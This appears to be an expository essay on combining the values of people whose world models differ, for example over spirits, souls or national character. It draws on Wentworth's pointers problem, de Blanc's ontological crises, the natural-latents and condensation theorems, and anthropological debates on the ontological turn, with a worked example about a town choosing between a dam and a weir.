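# Combining the values of people whose world models contain different hidden variables

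## Values over things that other people's world models leave out

An aggregation rule turns several people's values or preferences into one ranking or choice. Elections, cost-benefit analyses, and the methods that train AI systems on many users' ratings all do this. Theories of aggregation usually assume that people agree on what there is to value and differ only in how much they want each thing. This assumption fails when one person cares about something that another person's world model leaves out, such as a spirit, a soul, what a wrongdoer deserves, or the character of a nation. An AI or public body that serves both people then has to decide how to evaluate such a value, and whether to restate everyone's values in common terms before combining them.

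In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth considers a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, and a false belief that they are would not fulfil that want. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI working for this person should do. It could convince the person that the ghosts are happy, but that would only create the false belief, and nothing it did to the rest of the world would count as making a ghost happy.

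Wentworth argues that nearly all values, like values about ghosts, concern hidden variables. A person's *world model* is their picture of what exists and how it behaves, which they use to predict and to choose. Its *ontology* is the list of kinds of things and properties it contains. An *observable* is something that people with different world models can all check, such as whether water covers a spring. A *hidden variable* (statisticians say latent variable) is something that a world model includes but nobody observes directly. Atoms are hidden variables, and so is other people's happiness, which we infer from signs such as a smile that may be forced. Wentworth counts only the raw data of the senses as observed, so even trees and cars are inferred. The broader definition of an observable given here is enough for combining values, since neighbours with different theories of trees can still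 agree on whether one has fallen across the road.

People care about the things they infer, not about their own impressions of them, so whether a value is satisfied can depend on facts that the person never learns. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. Wentworth writes that hidden variables feel from the inside like pointers to real things. The *referent* of a hidden variable is the thing in the world, if any, that it stands for. The pointers problem is to work out which features of the world, or of somebody else's world model, correspond to a given person's hidden variables, and what "correspond" should mean. The prospects are good for "tree", because trees form a repeating pattern that even an alien would find useful for prediction, but "ghost" probably has no referent.

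An AI might try to avoid this problem by learning from people's judgements alone. If it shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking, they will mark down worlds where mass graves reach the news but overlook unreported genocides, and the AI may infer that they prefer atrocities to be hidden. If it instead describes its possible actions and asks people to rank them, the method works only for people who can think through the consequences and whose world models predict well and can represent the actions. A premodern farmer could hardly have ranked proposals for genetic engineering. Wentworth concludes that the AI must either plan with the person's world model, including its mistakes, or plan with a better one in which the things the person values may have no definition.

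Alignment researchers still treat the problem as open. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), an essay on describing concepts mathematically, cites Wentworth's worry that some of the things people value may not exist. Zarncke's *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes* (2026) lists the problem among the unsolved parts of value learning, though this is one person's quick, partly machine-assisted overview of the whole field.

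### Belief in spirits and an afterlife

Spirits matter to many people. *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports on Pew Research Center surveys of more than 50,000 adults in 36 countries, most of them interviewed in the first half of 2024. In the median country, 56% of adults said that parts of nature such as mountains, rivers or trees can have spirits or spiritual energy. The share was 28% in Israel, 48% in the United States and 87% in Ghana. Pew did not ask this question in Tunisia, so the median covers 35 countries. Belief that there is definitely or probably life after death ranged from 38% in Sweden to 85% in Indonesia, and a median of 38% believed that the spirits of their ancestors can help or harm them.

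These beliefs also don't simply track organised religion. Only 7% of Swedes call religion very important in their lives, but nearly two thirds of Swedes think that animals, parts of nature or objects can have spirits. Earlier Pew surveys found that younger adults were less religious than their elders in many countries, but Evans and colleagues found that they are at least as likely to hold such beliefs.

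The survey's questions were loose. Saying that a river *can* have a spirit is much weaker than believing that a certain spirit lives in a certain river and that a certain dam would injure it. The survey also did not measure how heavily people would weigh the belief against, say, cheaper water. Still, a government or an AI service with users across the United States clearly serves many people on both sides of the question, and cannot treat either side as negligible.

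### Values over worlds and scores over actions

A little notation shows where the trouble enters. Write $x$ for the observables, which everyone shares, and $z_i$ for the hidden variables in person $i$'s world model. Person $i$'s value function is then

$$v_i(x, z_i),$$

a number for each way the world could be, *as person i divides up the ways the world could be*. For someone who cares about ghosts, $z_i$ includes whether the ghosts are happy. For someone who has no such variable, it does not.

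Nobody knows $z_i$ for certain, so a person who has to choose works with an expectation. Let $P_i(x, z_i \mid a)$ be the probability that person $i$'s world model gives to each state of affairs if action $a$ goes ahead. The *own-model score* of the action is

$$S_i(a) = \sum_{x,\, z_i} P_i(x, z_i \mid a)\; v_i(x, z_i),$$

which is how good person $i$ expects the action to be, judged by person $i$'s own world model. It is the quantity that Wentworth's ranking of actions would elicit from an ideal reasoner.

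One person's value function $v_1$ depends on the observables $x$ and the state of the ghosts, $z_1$, while another's, $v_2$, depends on $x$ and, say, the state of people's immortal souls, $z_2$. Computing $v_1 + v_2$ requires a shared domain, meaning a single description of the world that both functions can take as input. There are two obvious ways to get one. The first is a *translation*, a rule that gives the value of one person's hidden variable from the variables of another world model, but such a rule exists only under certain conditions. The second is to pool the variables and define the sum over $(x, z_1, z_2)$, which is always possible. But evaluating an action then requires a single probability distribution over the pooled variables, and neither person has one, because the person who thinks about souls has no opinion on what a dam does to ghosts. Whoever constructs that distribution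 has to take a position on ghosts.

Own-model scores avoid these problems. $S_1$ and $S_2$ each map an action to a number, and both people have the same list of actions, whatever they believe the world contains. So $S_1(a) + S_2(a)$ is well defined without any translation between their models or any shared ontology beyond the observables and the actions.

Adding people's scores is convenient but has three problems. Errors in a person's beliefs can distort their score and therefore the total. The total is meaningful only if one person's 8 is comparable with another's. John Harsanyi's theorem, the classic argument for summing people's utilities, doesn't justify adding these scores because it assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. A person also can't score an action that has no place in their world model, as with Wentworth's farmer.

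Current methods for teaching AI systems the values of groups mostly assume a shared domain. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) make this assumption openly in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm takes a fixed list of value labels and asks people two sorts of question about pairs of behaviours: which behaviour better fits a given label, and which they prefer overall. From the answers about labels it learns one *grounding* for the whole society, which rates any behaviour on every label. From the overall preferences it learns a set of weights for each cluster of like-minded people. A cluster's score for a behaviour is the weighted sum of the behaviour's ratings. The algorithm therefore allows people to differ in their weights but not in how they rate behaviours on each label. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues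 grant that individuals could understand a value differently, but they assume a near-consensus on meaning, citing medicine as a real example, and hold that comparing value systems requires such a consensus. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends a similar assumption on the practical ground that value systems are easier to compare when they share one set of concepts.

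The assumption is reasonable in medicine, but much less so for a label like "respect for the dead", where one person ranks behaviours by their effect on souls and another by their effect on mourners. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that current alignment practice adjusts a system's outputs to people's preferences but does not address the layers where people represent the situation and model the world. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how much goes wrong as a result, but its description fits the method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fairly well.

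### Missing referents, shared words and different divisions

World models can fail to match in several ways, and the remedies differ.

The simplest case is a variable with *no referent*. If there are no ghosts, then "the ghosts are happy" corresponds to nothing in the world, and to nothing in the world model of someone who leaves ghosts out. Beliefs about such a variable can still be consistent and detailed, and a whole community can share them. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, imagine a television showing a computer-generated object, called a squirgle, that exists only on the screen. A viewer can recognise it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will stay there, and discover a scratch on it. A missing referent therefore doesn't make the believer's own-model score arbitrary or meaningless, but it leaves an outsider with nothing in their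 own model to translate the belief into. People often know that they disagree about whether something exists. A reader's comment on *A Test Suite for Concepts* suggests divinities as the typical example of concepts for which nearly everyone agrees that people disagree about this.

People sometimes use the same word, such as "soul", for different things. In Catholic teaching, God creates each human soul directly, and it belongs to one body, outlives it, and will rejoin it at the resurrection. In many Hindu schools, the *ātman* has no beginning and passes through a long series of bodies, including animal bodies. Buddhist doctrine accepts rebirth but denies that any permanent self passes from one life to the next. If asked whether a bull has an immortal soul, a Catholic who follows Aquinas will say no, a Hindu will very likely say yes, and a Buddhist may say that neither bulls nor people have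 one. If an AI asked all three whether policy should "protect souls" and added up their answers, it would be combining answers to different questions.

Survey questions have the same problem. Pew asked about "life after death" without defining it. In India, 43% of respondents said that it exists and 48% said that they believe in reincarnation, so at least some believe in reincarnation but did not say that there is life after death. Presumably the phrase suggested something more like heaven to them.

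The easiest mismatch to overlook is between people who divide the same facts differently. Two people may both want their nation to survive, but one thinks of the nation as a population, the people who live there and their descendants, while the other thinks of it as an essence, a character that the people carry and could lose. They may agree about every birth, every migrant and every change in the language spoken at home, and still disagree on whether the nation is dying. Neither has made a factual mistake that a census could correct.

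Philosophers have studied the pattern in less heated cases. *Ontological Realism* (Sider 2009) begins with Peter van Inwagen's question of what one must do to some objects to make them compose a further object. Some philosophers answer that one need do nothing, so the coins in a pocket and the Eiffel Tower already make up a single object. Others say the parts must be fastened together. Both camps agree about where the coins are. Something similar may happen in physics, where two theories can look equivalent but posit different entities. LeBrun, in *Equivalent Theories and Ontological Commitment*, considers this possibility serious enough to reject the usual rule that a theory is committed to the existence of whatever it quantifies over.

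Whether an outsider can work out a nation's essence from facts they already accept depends on what a believer in that essence would say under questioning. If the believer says that facts about language, law and custom fix the national character, an outsider could in principle compute it from those facts, however odd the exercise seems to them. If the believer says the character could vanish while all those facts stayed the same, it is a further entity, and the believer's value has no referent in the world model of an outsider who lacks that entity.

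In all of these mismatches, people's world models contain different variables, whereas in ordinary disagreement they contain the same ones. Suppose two engineers dispute whether a reservoir will silt up within thirty years. Both world models contain silt but assign it different probabilities ($P_i$), and in thirty years the engineers will know who was right. Or suppose two neighbours agree on every prediction, but one would give up more fish for more irrigation. Their value functions have the same inputs but weight them differently ($v_i$).

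The sceptic understands the word "ghost" and gives ghosts a probability near zero, so the existence of ghosts can be a variable in both world models. One could therefore object that a missing referent is only a factual disagreement. But the believer values the ghosts' happiness, which is neither high nor low in the world as the sceptic takes it to be. There is also no agreed observation that would settle the disagreement, as there is with the silt. The objection matters most for proposals to correct people's beliefs before combining their values, since those proposals treat the ghost as they would treat the silt.

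### The spring example

A small invented example makes it possible to compare methods on the same numbers. A town has asked an AI to choose between building a dam that would flood a spring, building a weir further upstream, and building nothing. Three residents have a say in the choice.

Ana believes a guardian spirit lives in the spring. Ben believes the souls of the dead buried there would suffer if anyone disturbed the place. Chen believes neither, and cares about the water supply. Each of them has given each option an own-model score from 0 to 10.

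| | Dam | Weir | No works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Ben | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Chen | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 25 | 20 |

The example also depends on the stipulation that Ana and Ben would score the options exactly as Chen does if their world models left out the spirit and the souls. They have no other objection to dams, and they need water as much as anyone.

Ana's 8 for the weir shows how a hidden variable gets into a score. Suppose Ana's value function gives 10 to a world where the spirit stays undisturbed, 0 to one where the works drive it out, and Chen's figures to a world with no spirit. Ana is sure the spirit exists and thinks the weir has an 80% chance of leaving it in peace, so the weir's expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Ben's 9 could likewise come from a 90% chance that the dead would notice nothing. Chen's 8 reflects the litres that a weir would deliver,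 so it measures something different from Ana's 8.

If we assume the three scales are comparable and add the own-model scores, the weir wins with 25 points. If the AI instead removes the spirit and the souls from the calculation because its own world model contains neither, all three residents score as Chen does, the totals become 30, 24 and 0, and the dam wins. A simple majority vote selects no works, because Ana and Ben both rank it first. Each of the three options therefore wins under some reasonable-looking procedure.

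An AI that received only the numbers in the table could not tell that the second calculation was possible. *Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 paper on aligning AI and institutions together, criticises preference models for capturing what people choose but leaving out why. A fourth resident who owned a fishing hut by the spring might also submit 0, 8 and 10, but no fact about spirits would be relevant to that person's scores. Knowing people's reasons also helps in finding new options. If the town offered to move the graves with the proper rites before building, Ben might raise his score for the dam well above 0, but Ana would not, because she believes the spirit lives in the water.

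## When one person's hidden variables can be expressed in another's

A translation would let Chen take account of Ana's spirit without believing in it, for example by matching each level of salt in the water to a state of the spirit. AI researchers first studied translations for a single agent that revises its model of what the world contains.

### Carrying a goal into a new world model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its world model. Programmers might tell a machine to hold a region at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine later adopts quantum physics, where atoms are no longer basic or sharply defined objects, it may be unable to tell which states of the world satisfy the goal. De Blanc calls this situation an *ontological crisis*, and the agent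 has to resolve it before it can plan. Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the machine's sensory inputs, whose possible values stay the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because builders care about the region itself, and the machine might learn to manipulate a signal that merely stands in for it.

De Blanc's remedy is a map $\phi$ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. If $U$ is the utility function on the old model, a new state $s$ gets the utility $U(\phi(s))$. The map can also assign a new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is then the probability-weighted average of their utilities.

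The hard part is choosing $\phi$. De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to some state with a certain probability, and the agent's sensors give a reading that depends on that state. Let $T_0^m$ be the old model's table of movement probabilities after action $m$, and $A_0$ its table of sensor readings in each state. $T_1^m$ and $A_1$ are the same tables for the new model. The procedure looks for $\phi$ together with a map $\psi$ in the other direction, such that either model can simulate the other. To predict what happens in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model with $\phi$, apply the old movement table, and translate the result back with $\psi$. With good maps this detour agrees with the new model's own prediction, and the sensor readings agree too. De Blanc measures each disagreement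 with the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they come apart, and chooses the maps that minimise the total:

$$\sum_m D(T_1^m \,\|\, \psi T_0^m \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_m D(T_0^m \,\|\, \phi T_1^m \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi).$$

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, got stuck in several different solutions. The best one matched each old end with the same end of the new corridor and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. The carried-over utility was 1 for the right-hand end and 0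 everywhere else, as one would hope.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and meant to open the subject. It works only for models of this kind that share the same sensors and actions, and the computation becomes impractical for large models. It also assumes that two models of one reality will resemble each other, which is safe for corridors. When the models hardly resemble each other, the search still returns the least bad pair of maps, and de Blanc doesn't specify how much disagreement would count as failure.

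This last feature matters if we borrow the method to translate between people. Chen's world model has one state for "weir built", while Ana's has two, one with the spirit still there and one with it gone. The map would send Chen's state to some mixture of Ana's two, giving it a value between 0 and 10. The exact number would depend on Ana's beliefs about spirits and on the details of the formula, since nothing in Chen's model distinguishes the two cases. The result is closer to Ana's own expected value, attached to Chen's state, than to a translation of the spirit into Chen's terms.

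### Conditions that guarantee a translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is certain to exist. They consider two agents who give the same probabilities to some observables but may explain them with entirely different hidden variables, a possibility the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. The agents may disagree about other observables.

Divide the agreed observables into two parts, $x_a$ and $x_b$, such as readings taken in two places. Let $z_1$ be the first agent's hidden variable and $z_2$ the second agent's. Agreement means that

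$$P_1(x_a, x_b) = P_2(x_a, x_b)$$

for every combination of readings. A hidden variable satisfies *mediation* if the two parts are independent once its value is known:

$$P_i(x_a, x_b \mid z_i) = P_i(x_a \mid z_i)\, P_i(x_b \mid z_i).$$

In other words, the variable accounts for all the dependence between the two parts. If we roll a die of unknown bias many times, early rolls help us predict later ones, but only because they give us evidence about the bias. Once we know the bias, the early rolls don't help any further, so the bias mediates between the rolls.

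A hidden variable satisfies *redundancy* if each part of the observables is enough on its own to fix its value. That is, there are functions $f_a$ and $f_b$ with

$$z_1 = f_a(x_a) = f_b(x_b).$$

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly like this, because many small patches of the picture would each reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a *natural latent*.

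Their theorem assumes that the agents agree on the observables and that each agent's own variable satisfies mediation. The first agent can then guarantee that $z_1$ is a function of $z_2$, whatever $z_2$ is, if and only if $z_1$ also satisfies redundancy.

To see why redundancy is sufficient, suppose somebody knows $z_2$ but is unsure about $z_1$. They could learn $z_1$ by observing $x_a$, which determines it. Because $x_b$ also determines $z_1$, learning $z_1$ would rule out some values of $x_b$ that had seemed possible. So $x_a$ would give information about $x_b$ even after $z_2$ was known, which contradicts mediation. Anyone who knows $z_2$ therefore knows $z_1$.

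Redundancy is necessary because the second agent may use almost anything as a hidden variable, including a copy of $x_a$. That copy satisfies mediation, since someone who knows $x_a$ learns nothing more about $x_b$ from seeing $x_a$ again. A guarantee that covers every possible $z_2$ must cover this copy, so $z_1$ must be a function of $x_a$. The same argument with a copy of $x_b$ shows that $z_1$ must also be a function of $x_b$, which is the other half of redundancy.

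A function that expresses one person's hidden variables in terms of another's is the translation needed to combine their values. If $z_1 = g(z_2)$, the first person's value function $v_1(x, z_1)$ becomes $v_1(x, g(z_2))$, which the second person can evaluate in their own world model. The theorem guarantees that $g$ exists but does not provide it. Wentworth and Lorell note that people still have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

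### Temperature and coins

Temperature, the example that de Blanc used to introduce ontological crises, is also Wentworth and Lorell's standard case of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, measuring either of two small chunks some distance apart gives a very precise estimate of the temperature of the whole, so redundancy nearly holds. Because the molecules move chaotically, once we know the temperature we can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the detailed state of the other, so mediation nearly holds as well.

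So if someone predicts the same readings, and their hidden variables account for the link between the chunks, those variables determine the temperature, or very nearly do. This is true whether they think in terms of molecular speeds, total energy or quantum states. De Blanc's machine could therefore keep its goal after the change of physics, provided both theories make the same predictions about the region.

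Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If $z_2$ fails the mediation condition by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and $z_1$ fails the redundancy condition by $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then someone who knows $z_2$ has at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about $z_1$.

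Their example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches, because they are independent once the bias is known. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem then implies that knowing only the bias leaves an average of at most about 0.12 bits.

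Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is hard to predict only for coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. These are around 6% of the possible coins, and each contributes up to one bit of uncertainty. For the other coins, a person whose world model contains the bias but no concept of a majority can still predict the majority.

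The translation works in only one direction. We learn very little about the bias from the majority, since a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 95% of the time will almost always have the same majority. However, two variables that are both natural latents over the same observables determine each other.

How we divide up the observables also matters. A single roll of a die reveals little about its bias, but 500 rolls reveal it quite well, so the bias is close to a natural latent over two batches of 500 and far from one over single rolls. Using large groups may also help with the character of a nation, if the believer thinks that customs fix it. Two large random halves of the population would then reveal it about equally well, and an outsider who predicts the same facts about both halves, and can explain why they are alike, has variables that fix the national character.

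Part of a person's hidden variable may be translatable even when the observables reveal the variable only loosely. A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post, gives an example of such a variable. The temperature of a room affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know exactly what the temperature is. The post argued that in such cases there is always a coarser variable that the observables do settle. Here it would be whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs, provided that goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures. The post's proof contained an error, but a new one followed in August 2026, and a computer has checked it.

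Wentworth and Lorell think that people normally share concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already picked out the likely referents, and researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks. This is weak evidence that people share concepts of things they rarely or never observe, such as spirits.

### The spirit in the spring

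Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss spirits, so applying their theorem to the spring example is an inference, not one of their results.

Suppose at first that the town can only build the dam or build nothing. Ana is sure that the dam would drive the spirit out and that the spirit will stay if nobody builds. An aerial photograph or a depth gauge would show whether water covers the spring, and Ana and Chen expect the same readings from both. From either reading alone, Ana can infer whether the spirit has stayed. Once she knows that, neither reading adds anything about the other, except when an instrument is faulty. Both conditions hold, so Chen's world model must contain something that determines the state of the spirit, which is whether the spring is flooded. Chen can therefore restate Ana's value as 10 for an open spring and 0 for a flooded one, without mentioning spirits.

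This translation breaks down when the weir is added. Ana gives the spirit an 80% chance of staying if the town builds the weir. Nothing in the example suggests that its departure would be observable, so she could inspect the finished weir and the spring and still not know whether it had stayed. Her uncertainty is 0.72 bits, about twelve times the 0.058 bits in the coin example. No two separate observables each reveal the spirit's state, so redundancy fails and the theorem gives no guarantee.

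The theorem is about whether a translation is guaranteed whatever the other person's hidden variables are. Even without that guarantee, a particular person may happen to have the right variables for a translation to exist. For example, a neighbour who calls the spirit by another name, but thinks it comes and goes on the same occasions, has a variable that matches Ana's perfectly. Chen has no such variable, at least as the example stands.

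Suppose instead that Ana believed a departing spirit always turns the water bitter and kills the willows on the far bank, and that neither happens for any other reason. Suppose also that Chen expected the two signs to occur together, and just as often as Ana did. Chen would need some explanation, perhaps salt rising in the groundwater. If that explanation fully accounted for the link between the signs, then by the theorem the salt would determine the state of the spirit. Ana might object that she doesn't care about salt, but as long as the spirit leaves exactly when the salt rises, this makes no difference to how she ranks the outcomes.

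The translation could fail if the town were able to filter out the salt. Ana and Chen would both predict sweet water and healthy willows after filtering, but Ana might think the spirit had left anyway. The signs would then no longer reveal the spirit's state, and an AI that restated Ana's value in terms of salt would favour a filtering plant that she regards as useless. The conditions therefore have to hold under every action the AI is considering. A translation that worked well in the past can fail for a new technology, and people are likely to want an AI's help with new technologies.

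Ana's beliefs may also lead her to expect things that Chen does not. She might say that if the spirit leaves, there is a 60% chance of an illness in the town within a year, while Chen puts the chance at 5%. Because they disagree about illness, it can't serve as one of the signs that a translation relies on. But whether an illness occurs is now evidence about whose world model is right. If Ana judged that the spirit had left and an illness followed within a year, the odds would shift by a factor of 12 towards her world model. A year without illness would shift them by a factor of about 2.4 towards Chen's.

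The beliefs that are hardest to translate, those about spirits that leave no trace, are therefore also the hardest to test. Most actual beliefs about spirits probably involve some signs that seem real to the believer but are too irregular to translate or test cleanly.

### Whole systems of hidden variables

A natural latent is a single variable, whereas people's world models contain thousands of variables, some about everything and some about one particular tree. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) covers the whole system of variables at once. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerk keeps notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook tagged with any question the visitor asks. The aim is to fetch as little text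 as possible. Material that several answers share, such as the mathematics behind both fluid mechanics and population growth, should therefore go in its own notebook with all the relevant tags. If the clerk copied it into each specialised notebook, they would have to fetch it twice for a visitor who asked about both subjects.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin decides whether three words will be about animals or tools, and each word is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". A system that stores each word whole needs two bits per word, so it reads four bits to answer a question about the first two words. Those words contain only three bits of information, because they share a topic. A system that stores the topic once, tagged for all three words, plus one further bit for each word, reads only three bits. If the topic is tagged for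 only the second and third words, the system reads four bits again.

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem applies to any two systems that answer every set of questions as efficiently as possible. Any notebook in one system, together with all the notebooks that carry at least the same tags, determines the corresponding notebooks in the other system, and vice versa. A version with error terms covers systems that are nearly as efficient. The agreement between natural latents is the special case where a single variable underlies all the observables. The theorem also allows people to draw the line between general and specific concepts in different places, since only the combined contents of a notebook and those above it have to match.

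Demski points out that the lowest cost is not always achievable, even approximately. One example is two fair coins and a card that records whether they match. Any two of these three items are independent, so a shared notebook would have nothing to hold, and the clerk must fetch three bits for a visitor who asks about all three, though two would be enough. Follow-up work in 2026 has looked for conditions loose enough to fit natural data but strict enough to force agreement. The examples so far are mostly artificial, such as sets of dice with unknown biases. Kirchner used the cost measure to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models and got sensible results on data whose structure was known in advance, but did not test whether two low-cost systems find the same concepts. Demski adds that the theory leaves out the effort of computation and that its way of fetching notebooks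 is artificial, so there is little reason yet to think that human world models come close to the lowest cost.

The theory would treat Ana's model of the spring as wasteful, though this is again an inference. The most efficient system contains no hidden states beyond those needed to reproduce the answers. If all the questions are about water, fish and buildings, the 0.72 bits about whether the spirit survived the weir don't help answer any of them, and the objectivity theorem does not apply to a model that includes those bits.

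The result depends on the list of questions, so it isn't a case against Ana. Demski stresses that the list can include anything people want to know, not just observations. If "Is the spirit still there?" is on the list, Ana's notebook on the spirit is necessary, and Chen's system cannot answer the question. Ana and Chen would have to agree on the questions before they could use the theorem to show that their concepts match.

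## Anthropologists and philosophers on translating between worlds

The mathematical work on translation assumes that people with different hidden variables still live in one world and can agree on some observables. Some anthropologists don't take this for granted. Earlier anthropologists described one nature and many cultures, each with its own view of nature. Supporters of the *ontological turn*, a movement that grew from the late 1990s, propose that worlds may differ as well as worldviews, as Heywood (2017) explains in the encyclopedia entry *Ontological turn, the*.

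### Beer and blood

*Perspectival Anthropology and the Method of Controlled Equivocation* (Viveiros de Castro, 2004) uses the name *perspectivism* for a set of ideas found across Indigenous America. According to these ideas, humans, animals and spirits all have the same kind of soul, and therefore the same concepts. But their bodies differ, so the same concepts pick out different things. Jaguars see manioc beer where humans see blood, and tapirs see their ceremonial house where humans see a muddy salt lick. Viveiros de Castro describes this as "a single view of different worlds".

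Translators usually look for two descriptions of the same object, as when "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" both turn out to mean Venus. The jaguar and the human instead use the same word, "beer", for different things. In a common type of myth, someone lost in the forest reaches a strange village, gladly accepts a gourd of beer, and finds it full of human blood. Viveiros de Castro calls it an *equivocation* when two parties use a word this way without realising that their understandings differ. *Controlled equivocation* is translation that keeps the difference in view instead of searching for a synonym, and that lets the foreign concept alter the translator's own language.

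Viveiros de Castro once had to explain such a difference to a friend. The Brazilian singer Milton Nascimento had visited the Cashinahua of Amazonia and named an album *Txai*, after the word they used to address visitors. The friend wanted a sleeve note saying that it meant "brother", but it is closer to "brother-in-law", and a man can use it for an outsider or even an enemy. Both words can be friendly, but Brazilian listeners who read "brother" would have missed that the Cashinahua were greeting the singer as someone from another family.

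The jaguar is an easy case in one respect, because the rule "the jaguar's beer is our blood" translates one party's variable into the other's. Somebody who knew the rule could work out how a jaguar would value the contents of any gourd. But Viveiros de Castro denies that both parties are looking at the same liquid, as an outsider would naturally assume. When the ethnographer Gerald Weiss wrote that different beings in the Campa world see the same things differently, Viveiros de Castro replied that this turns the Indigenous idea upside down. On the perspectivist account, no liquid exists apart from all points of view, so the two parties do not even share the observables.

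### Four ontologies and the Andean mountains

In *Beyond Nature and Culture*, the French anthropologist Philippe Descola sorts ontologies by whether people think other beings resemble them in their inner lives, their bodies, both or neither.

| Ontology | Inner life | Body | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animism | Similar | Different | Achuar women in the upper Amazon treat the manioc in their gardens as children |
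| Totemism | Similar | Similar | The Nungar of south-western Australia divide into a cockatoo half and a crow half, each sharing traits with its bird |
| Naturalism | Different | Similar | Modern Europeans hold that people and dogs consist of the same chemicals, but that only people have a culture |
| Analogism | Different | Different | Classical Chinese medicine connects unlike things, such as the liver, wood and the spring |

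Heywood points out that Descola wants to describe these schemes accurately, whereas Viveiros de Castro wants to use them to unsettle the anthropologist's own. Descola's table could serve as a common vocabulary, since it describes all four ontologies in the same two terms, inner life and body. But it would impose that distinction on someone who does not separate the two.

Marisol de la Cadena, an anthropologist from Peru, works with Quechua speakers for whom certain mountains are *tirakuna*, or earth beings. In *Indigenous Cosmopolitics in the Andes* (2010) she describes a protest in Cuzco against a proposed mine. She opposed the mine because it would destroy the pastures on which families depended. Nazario Turpo, a Quechua ritual specialist, shared that worry but also feared that the mountain Ausangate would not tolerate the mine and might kill people in anger. De la Cadena argues that "mountain"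 and "earth being" are not two names for one thing that both parties recognise, though their worlds overlap enough for them to march together.

### Ontology as a method

Martin Holbraad and Morten Axel Pedersen defend a weaker version in *The Ontological Turn* (2017). They treat ontology as a way for anthropologists to question their own concepts, and make no claim about how many worlds exist. As Heywood puts it, nobody is asserting that Cuban diviners live in a different universe from ours. If someone points to a tree and calls it a spirit, the anthropologist should ask how the concepts of tree and spirit would have to change for the statement to make sense.

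Diviners in Cuba told the anthropologist Martin Holbraad that their oracles could not be wrong. If "you are bewitched" described a person's condition, it could be false. Holbraad therefore proposes that the verdict changes the person instead of describing them, much as a registrar's words make two people married. On that understanding of truth, the diviners' claim is coherent.

Heywood raises two difficulties with the method. First, it assumes at least that concepts and things may not be separate, which many of the people anthropologists study would reject. Second, some Cubans doubt what the oracles tell them. Holbraad replies that these people doubt whether a particular verdict was real divination, not whether real divination can err. Even if Holbraad is right, the method explains what a diviner means but not whether anyone is bewitched.

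### The argument against a neutral vocabulary

The claims of the ontological turn can be assembled into an argument that no neutral shared ontology exists:

1. Each people has an ontology, and some of these differ deeply from the outsider's.
2. The differences are between worlds, and not between beliefs about one world.
3. Anyone who restates a claim in the terms of another ontology changes the claim.
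4. Two ontologies can have so little in common that no third vocabulary could express both.
5. So any common vocabulary belongs to one side.

The anthropologist David Graeber's fieldwork in Madagascar casts doubt on the idea that each people has an ontology. Graeber had written that a charm called Ravololona cannot really protect crops from hail. Viveiros de Castro objected that Graeber was overruling the Merina, the people of the island's central highlands. Graeber (2015), in *Radical alterity is just another way of saying "reality"*, replied that nobody he met during fieldwork near the charm's home between 1989 and 1991 called themselves Merina, and that people there said such things about Ravololona all the time. Arguing about charms was a popular entertainment, and the most common remark about spirits was "I don't know".

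Most of the doubters said that other hail charms worked, or probably did, and only a few rejected them all. Still, the evidence counts against assigning an ontology to a whole people. Graeber also notes that ideas about medicine were much the same across the island, while ideas about ancestors varied. Two villagers might then share a reality for medicine but not for ancestors, and there is no obvious reason why they couldn't share one with Londoners for epidemiology. An institution that wants to know what Ana values should therefore ask her, not an expert on her people.

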